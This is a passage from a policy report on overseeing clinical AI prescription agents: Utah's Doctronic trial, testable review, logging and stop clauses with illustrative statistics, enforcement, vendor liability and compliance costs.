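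Some physicians also object that the agent works without the patient's full medical record. The state considered requiring access to the record or a free telehealth visit, but decided only to recommend these and to note why patients decline. It argued that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, and that the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. But the same memorandum calls for laboratory results for apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which weakens the second argument. A better rule would require the record, or at least the relevant test, for those two drugs and make the record optional for the rest.

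Mello warns that approving one limited use can quickly lead to much wider use, and Utah has about 40 more proposals to evaluate. However, new pilots do not by themselves remove physicians from the Doctronic trial, and the Nolla pilot has its own stages of review. The greater risk is that officials treat Doctronic's record on prescription renewals as evidence that another company's agent can safely start a treatment.

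### What to fix before the first patient

A rule for widening autonomy should settle the following points before anyone has results to defend.

| Point | Doctronic agreement | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 250 patients, then 1,000 | A number of renewals for each group of similar drugs, based on the error rate to rule out |
| Definition of an error | None | A decision that a clinician with the full record would have changed, graded by the harm it could cause |
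| Judges | Licensed physicians, in practice Doctronic's own | Clinicians whom the company neither chooses nor pays, and who judge before seeing the agent's decision |
| Pass mark | Benchmarks without numbers | A maximum error rate and a confidence level |
| Timing of phase two review | No deadline | One working day |
| Changes to the agent | No rule on retesting | A new model or looser settings restart the count |
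| Going back a stage | No specific conditions | Named events that restore prior approval |

The definition of an error can decide the result. On the May figures, the error rate among recommended renewals is 9% if any request for more information counts as an error, 3% if both physicians must have doubts, and apparently zero if only serious reported harm counts. A company that could choose the definition afterwards would have little trouble passing. Wrong refusals also need a limit, since an agent could otherwise pass by escalating almost everything.

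The sample size should follow from the pass mark. For the hypothetical medication service, the break-even point for prior approval is one serious injury in 13,000 renewals. Confirming that the service stays below that rate would take about 40,000 renewals. Counting serious errors instead of injuries is faster. If one serious error in 20 injures someone, the limit is equivalent to one serious error in 650 renewals, and 1,950 renewals without one would be enough. If planted errors show that the judges catch only 70% of mistakes, the number rises to about 2,800.

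Requiring zero errors is simple, but even an agent with an error rate one-third of the limit would fail this test about 63% of the time. The hospital could allow one detected error if it raised the sample to about 4,400 renewals, but it has to choose the plan in advance, as with planted errors.

### When to go back a stage

The state can modify or cancel the Doctronic trial, but cancelling it over a problem with one drug would be drastic, and officials may hesitate when thousands of patients depend on the service. Restoring prior approval for that drug is easier to justify, and the rule can make this automatic.

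One serious injury that an agent's error probably caused should be enough to restore prior approval for the drug concerned. For errors that hurt nobody, the hospital needs a threshold that chance alone will rarely trigger. Suppose the acceptable rate is one serious error in 650 renewals and judges read all 1,000 renewals in phase two. Five detected errors would then be a reasonable trigger, because five or more would occur only about 2% of the time at the acceptable rate, but about 97% of the time if 1% of renewals were wrong.

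The threshold has to be lower once judges read only a sample. A single serious error in a 10% sample suggests that about nine more have gone unread. After finding one, the hospital should read every recent renewal of that drug and approve new ones in advance until it knows the cause. The hospital should also return to the previous stage if reviews fall behind schedule or the judges begin to miss many more planted errors.

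If a company has let most of its physician reviewers go by phase three, it can't go back to prior approval for thousands of renewals overnight, and patients could run out of tablets. The agreement should require the company to keep enough physicians on call, or to limit the service to the number of renewals its physicians could review. Patients also need a plan for when the agreement ends. If the state or Doctronic ends it without notice, the agent loses its legal protection immediately, and a patient with three tablets left needs the name of a doctor who will renew the prescription.

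## Writing rules that can be tested and enforced

Utah's agreement with Doctronic names benchmarks but no passing scores, so the company cannot fail them. Many oversight rules similarly state a sound principle but leave everyone to decide later what it means. An inspector can enforce a rule only if it specifies who must do what, how to check that they did it, and what happens if they didn't.

### Five parts of a testable clause

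"Effective human oversight" is a reasonable aim for a law, but a hospital and an inspector could disagree about every word of it. To turn it into a clause, the drafter has to supply five things:

- Duty-holder: the organisation or post that must comply.
- Requirement: an action or result that someone can measure.
- Test: who checks, how often, on how many cases, and what counts as a pass.
- Record: the evidence that the duty-holder must keep.
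- Consequence: what follows from a failure.

Even detailed laws can omit one of these. The EU's AI Act lets developers leave some oversight measures to the hospital. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the hospital's duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly oblige it to set up complex oversight. A developer could therefore specify a careful review process that nobody has to run. They also point out that the technical standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but does not set the minimum score an agent must reach before it can be sold.

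### Three clauses for the medication service

The clauses below are for the hypothetical medication service. All the thresholds are illustrative, and a regulator or hospital would have to set its own from real data.

| Part | Review | Logging | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | The hospital, through the senior clinician who owns the service | The hospital, which must pass the duty on to each vendor by contract | The hospital, through the same senior clinician |
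| Requirement | Reviewers catch at least 54 of 60 planted errors and wrongly change or refuse no more than 3 of 300 correct proposals | For any renewal in the past three years, staff can produce every input, agent version, message and approval within one working day | Any reviewer or supervising nurse can stop all outgoing prescriptions within 60 seconds, and staff have a list of unfinished cases within 15 minutes |
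| Test | Every quarter, clinicians from outside the service write the planted cases and judge the real ones | Once a year, an inspector picks 60 renewals from pharmacies' records and asks for the hospital's file on each | Twice a year, once at night, an outside observer times an unannounced drill |
| Record | Each case, the reviewer's decision and the time it took | The 60 files and a list of any gaps | The times of the stop order and the last outgoing message, and the list of cases |
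| Consequence | The hospital halves each reviewer's daily caseload until the team passes a repeat test | The hospital fixes any gap within ten working days. If more than three files have gaps, the agents send no prescriptions until it does | The agents send no prescriptions until the hospital passes a repeat drill |

The pass mark for review allows for luck. A team with a true catch rate of 80% would pass only about 3% of the time, while a team with a true rate of 95% would pass about 97% of the time. If the clause only required "a catch rate of 90%", the hospital and the inspector could argue about whether 53 out of 60 was a failure or bad luck. Without the limit on wrong refusals, a team could catch every planted error by refusing everything.

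For the logging test, the inspector starts from pharmacies' records because checking the hospital's log wouldn't uncover renewals missing from it. If all 60 files are complete, the inspector can be 95% confident that more than 95% of the hospital's files are complete. The stopping clause measures the time until the last outgoing message because a fault can keep reaching patients after the nurse presses the button.

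Each consequence protects patients immediately, without waiting for a regulator to prove a case. Fines are better suited to punishing concealment. Reed and colleagues describe an incentive to monitor less, which applies to testing too, since a hospital that feared fines would have a reason to make its tests easy. The rules should therefore impose no fine for a failed test that the hospital reports and corrects, and a heavy fine for faking or deleting results.

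### A clause that protects nobody

Compare the review clause with this one:

> The hospital shall ensure meaningful human oversight of its AI agents by appropriately trained staff, and shall document that oversight.

Suppose the hospital writes a policy, gives one doctor a two-hour online course and has that doctor approve 1,000 renewals in five hours, or 18 seconds each. An inspector would find the policy, a training certificate and a software record of every approval, and would struggle to prove a breach. If the records agent had been returning outdated medication lists all day, the doctor would probably have approved the renewals anyway.

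Adding a number to such a clause doesn't necessarily fix it. If the clause required at least one minute per case, the doctor could leave each case open while answering email. The review clause is harder to evade because it measures the errors that reviewers catch, though a hospital could still cheat by telling reviewers which cases were planted.

### Outcome-based and prescriptive rules

An outcome-based rule, such as "reviewers must catch most dangerous errors", specifies a result and leaves the method open. A prescriptive rule, such as "a prescriber must open the patient's record before approving", specifies the method.

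Outcome-based rules make it harder for organisations to avoid responsibility. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to use the system and act on its output. Similarly, a hospital under an outcome-based rule could not blame its AI agents. In practice, though, such rules become less strict once a regulator publishes guidance, because regulators are often more lenient with organisations that followed it. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like "due diligence".

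Prescriptive rules are easier to audit because an inspector can check whether a test took place or a document exists without judging the quality of either. Reed and colleagues criticise this approach in the AI Act, because meeting the requirements improves safety only if lawmakers predicted the right ones. Prescriptive rules also become outdated faster. A 2024 rule requiring reviewers to read each agent's written reasoning would already be losing value, because models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down.

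Small clinics are usually better off with prescriptive rules, because they handle too few cases to measure outcomes. Confirming that the medication service meets its safety limit takes 40,000 injury-free renewals. A hospital that handles 1,000 renewals a day could collect them in 40 working days, but a clinic that handles 20 a day would need eight years. The clinic can much more easily follow a short list of conditions, such as using only the version and settings that the developer tested, keeping reviewers under a fixed caseload and never switching on automatic sending.

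Some outcomes have no agreed measure, such as whether the intake agent asked sensible questions about a symptom. Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, so that other professionals can judge it as they judge each other. British law on self-driving vehicles uses a similar test, the "careful and competent" human driver. Reed and colleagues accept that society might tolerate a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists were scarce and the system greatly shortened the wait. A healthcare standard should specify who may accept that trade-off, because a vendor could otherwise use any waiting list to justify a weaker agent.

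Large hospitals should therefore use outcome-based rules for review, where they can measure results, and prescriptive rules for safeguards that must be in place before anything goes wrong, such as a stop control that the agents cannot disable.

### Means of enforcement

No single authority could enforce all three clauses. The table lists the main means available, with a current example of each.

| Means | Current example | Main weakness |
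|---|---|---|
| Device approval and conformity assessment | Independent bodies assess medical software in class IIa or higher in the EU | It covers the product and not the hospital's staffing |
| Hospital accreditation | The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance for American hospitals in 2025 | The guidance is voluntary, and accreditation surveys are usually years apart |
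| Professional discipline | Utah can discipline doctors, but has waived some conduct rules for the named prescriber in the Doctronic trial | It reaches individual professionals, but not the vendor or the manager who set the workload |
| Payment conditions | Private Medicare Advantage plans must have a suitable professional review medical denials | The payer can see that someone signed, but not how carefully they read |
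| Procurement contracts | British financial firms must secure information and audit access from certain suppliers | A small buyer has little bargaining power unless a regulator sets the terms |
| Independent audit | Utah's newest health AI pilots have outside evaluators | An audit covers one period, and an auditor who wants repeat business may be lenient |
| Fines | The AI Act allows up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties on high-risk systems | Someone has to detect the breach, and a fine on a public hospital takes money from patient care |
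| Liability | New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | It works only after an injury, and the patient may not know that an agent was involved |

Much of the software in a hospital never goes through an approval process, although approval is often the first remedy people propose. A task force report from Minnesota's medical association (MMA, 2026) notes that no national policy guides the development and adoption of AI that isn't a medical device. The association considers the powers of the federal consumer protection and health privacy agencies too limited to fill the gap.

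In the EU, developers generally classify their own AI systems first. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study covered many sectors and was done before the AI Act became law, so the figure for medical software could be quite different. But if experts can't determine which rules apply, a developer with a commercial interest will probably choose the lighter ones.

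Enforcement also needs inspectors. EU countries' authorities can inspect premises without warning, demand documents and, under certain conditions, see source code. These powers matter more because patients cannot sue under the AI Act, although they can sue under other laws. Germany's draft law proposed 100 staff for its national body, which would cover every sector. If ten of them inspected hospitals in pairs, and each pair visited 45 a year, it would take about eight years to cover the country's roughly 1,800 hospitals. Recruitment will be hard too. Gardhouse and colleagues report base pay of $52,000–109,000 for senior technical roles at the EU's AI Office, compared with $126,000–175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

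Because there are so few inspectors, hospitals would have to run most tests themselves and send in the results, and inspectors would repeat a few without warning. This is another reason to write tests that someone outside the hospital can repeat.

Contracts can bind suppliers that a health regulator has no authority over. Reed and colleagues describe how Britain's financial regulator requires firms that outsource important work to obtain three promises from their suppliers: to disclose developments that could affect the service, to cooperate with the regulator, and to give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering standard terms for financial customers. A health regulator could require similar promises from suppliers of agents, so a small clinic would get the right to see messages between agents without negotiating for it.

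### Who should answer for harm?

The AMA's liability framework, released on 29 October 2026, gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. In the association's view, doctors should not have to protect patients from an AI system when other parties largely control how it is built and used.

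The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such a clause can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses from a claim, even if the vendor caused the harm.

Two weeks later the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians if an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation or the vendor held responsible for harmful errors.

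Provider groups have told the FDA that developers should be accountable for their tools. Hospitals generally agree, and argue that flaws in opaque systems are hard for them to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new monitoring duties that ignore a product's actual risk. If both sides got their way, a product that its manufacturer considered low risk might have no one monitoring it.

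The case for placing duties on hospitals is that they control the workload, the records and how easily reviewers can refuse a proposal. Clinicians also have some control, because they can read the patient's file and refuse to sign. One member of an AMA panel, quoted by Medical Economics, said physicians who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The same speaker wanted developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and can't do, and it is hardly fair to hold physicians responsible without that disclosure.

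Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. This approach fits multi-agent systems best, because no company in the supply chain knows how the whole system works, but it is also the hardest to apply without good logs.

### One harmful renewal, three vendors

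Suppose the hypothetical hospital bought its records agent from vendor A, its medication agent from vendor B and its coordinating agent from vendor C. The 67-year-old man who takes lisinopril has just started spironolactone, another drug that can raise potassium. Vendor A's agent returns a six-week-old medication list that doesn't include spironolactone. Vendor B's agent doesn't check the list's date and proposes renewing the lisinopril. Vendor C's agent passes the proposal to the reviewer, whose screen doesn't show the date because the hospital removed it to save space. The reviewer, who has 30 seconds per case, approves the renewal. The man is later admitted with a dangerously high potassium level.

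| View | Who would answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AMA framework, October | Vendors A and B, the hospital and possibly the reviewer, each for their own part | The patient may have to pursue four parties |
| AMA policy, November | The hospital and the vendors, because the hospital required the reviewer to use the service | A complete shield could give reviewers less reason to check |
| Provider groups | The vendors | Each can argue that its agent worked as designed, and none of them removed the date |
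| Duties on the hospital | The hospital, for the screen and the workload | Vendor A has little reason to fix its agent unless the hospital can recover the money |
| Duties on clinicians | The reviewer, who signed | The reviewer could not see the date and had no time to look for it |

A contract could override most of these views. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If all three vendors had similar clauses and a court enforced them, the hospital and the reviewer could be liable for the whole claim. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI does, so the Alabama result may not be typical.

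The hospital should compensate the patient first, because he chose the hospital and had no dealings with the vendors. It should then be able to recover a share from each vendor based on the log. Vendor A would probably owe the most if its agent had labelled an old list as current. The AMA's insurance proposal would help, since a small vendor might otherwise be unable to pay.

The reviewer should be liable only for ignoring something visible that they had time to read. A legal shield for physicians could adopt the same limit by protecting a reviewer who followed the required checks at a hospital that met its review clause. If the hospital had failed the test and kept the same caseload, the claim could shift to the hospital. The condition "used as intended" is too vague, because a vendor may intend reviewers to approve cases in five seconds.

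### Who would write the standard

European technical standards for AI, including the planned one on human oversight, come from a joint committee whose members are largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may take part, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that few do, often because they lack money or don't know that they can. The committee needs industry's knowledge, such as how agents fail and what a log can record, but industry also benefits from tests that its products already pass.

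Wider consultation doesn't necessarily solve this. More than a thousand people and organisations contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, yet critics said that several American developers had privileged access near the end of the process. One of those critics, Amin Oueslati, co-wrote the Gardhouse paper, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the complaint. Companies with a stake in the rules can also fund research on regulation. Microsoft, which sells AI, funded the work by Reed and colleagues, though their proposal to regulate AI suppliers more closely hardly favours the company.

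Physicians want a larger role. In its 2025 position on the federal AI action plan, the AMA called clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid for its purpose and fits the standard of care. It wants national standards, with physicians meaningfully represented. A 2026 resolution from one of the AMA's sections cites existing policy that gives medical specialty societies a role in clinical validation.

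Clinicians should decide which errors are dangerous, because few other people can. But the AMA's members would also benefit from a standard that required their approval and made someone else liable for mistakes. The AMA had already sought to limit physicians' liability in an earlier set of AI principles. Hospitals also have a conflict of interest, because a higher caseload limit saves them money.

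A standards committee could reduce these conflicts by dividing the work. Clinicians and patients could define harmful errors, developers could report known failures and say which tests are feasible, and a public body with its own statisticians could set the pass marks. No group should hold a majority of votes, and members should disclose who pays them. The public body should also pay patients and small clinics for their time, or they will miss most meetings. Prescriptive clauses should expire after about three years unless the committee renews them.

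### What compliance would cost

The tests in the three clauses take much less time than the oversight they check. The hours below are invented but plausible for the medication service.

| Test | Work involved | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Each quarter, 20 hours to write 60 planted cases, 3 hours to review them and 15 hours to judge 300 real decisions | 152 |
| Logging | 60 files at 15 minutes each | 15 |
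| Stopping | Two drills, with six people for two hours each | 24 |
| Total | | 191 |

At $150 an hour, the tests would cost about $29,000 a year, or 11 cents per renewal if the service handles 250,000 renewals a year. Reviewing every renewal for three minutes would cost about $1.9 million a year, so the tests would add about 1.5% to the cost of review.

The benefit of the tests depends on what they find. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 daily proposals are wrong and overwork cuts the reviewers' catch rate from 90% to 60%. Six more wrong renewals would then get through each day. If the quarterly test revealed the problem two months before anyone would otherwise have noticed, it would prevent about 250 of these errors. If the reviewers were already doing well and continued to, the money spent on testing would provide only reassurance.

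AdvaMed's complaint about burdens that ignore risk is partly valid here. Appointment bookings don't need quarterly tests with planted errors, and applying the full set of tests to every agent would waste money that a hospital could spend on reviewers.

Most of these costs are fixed, so small clinics would pay more per renewal. A clinic with 5,000 renewals a year would pay nearly $6 per renewal for the same tests. Fifty such clinics using the same product could share the planted cases and the outside clinicians who write them, or the developer could supply both under a regulator's supervision. Each clinic would still have to run its own stop drill to check that its night staff know where the stop button is.
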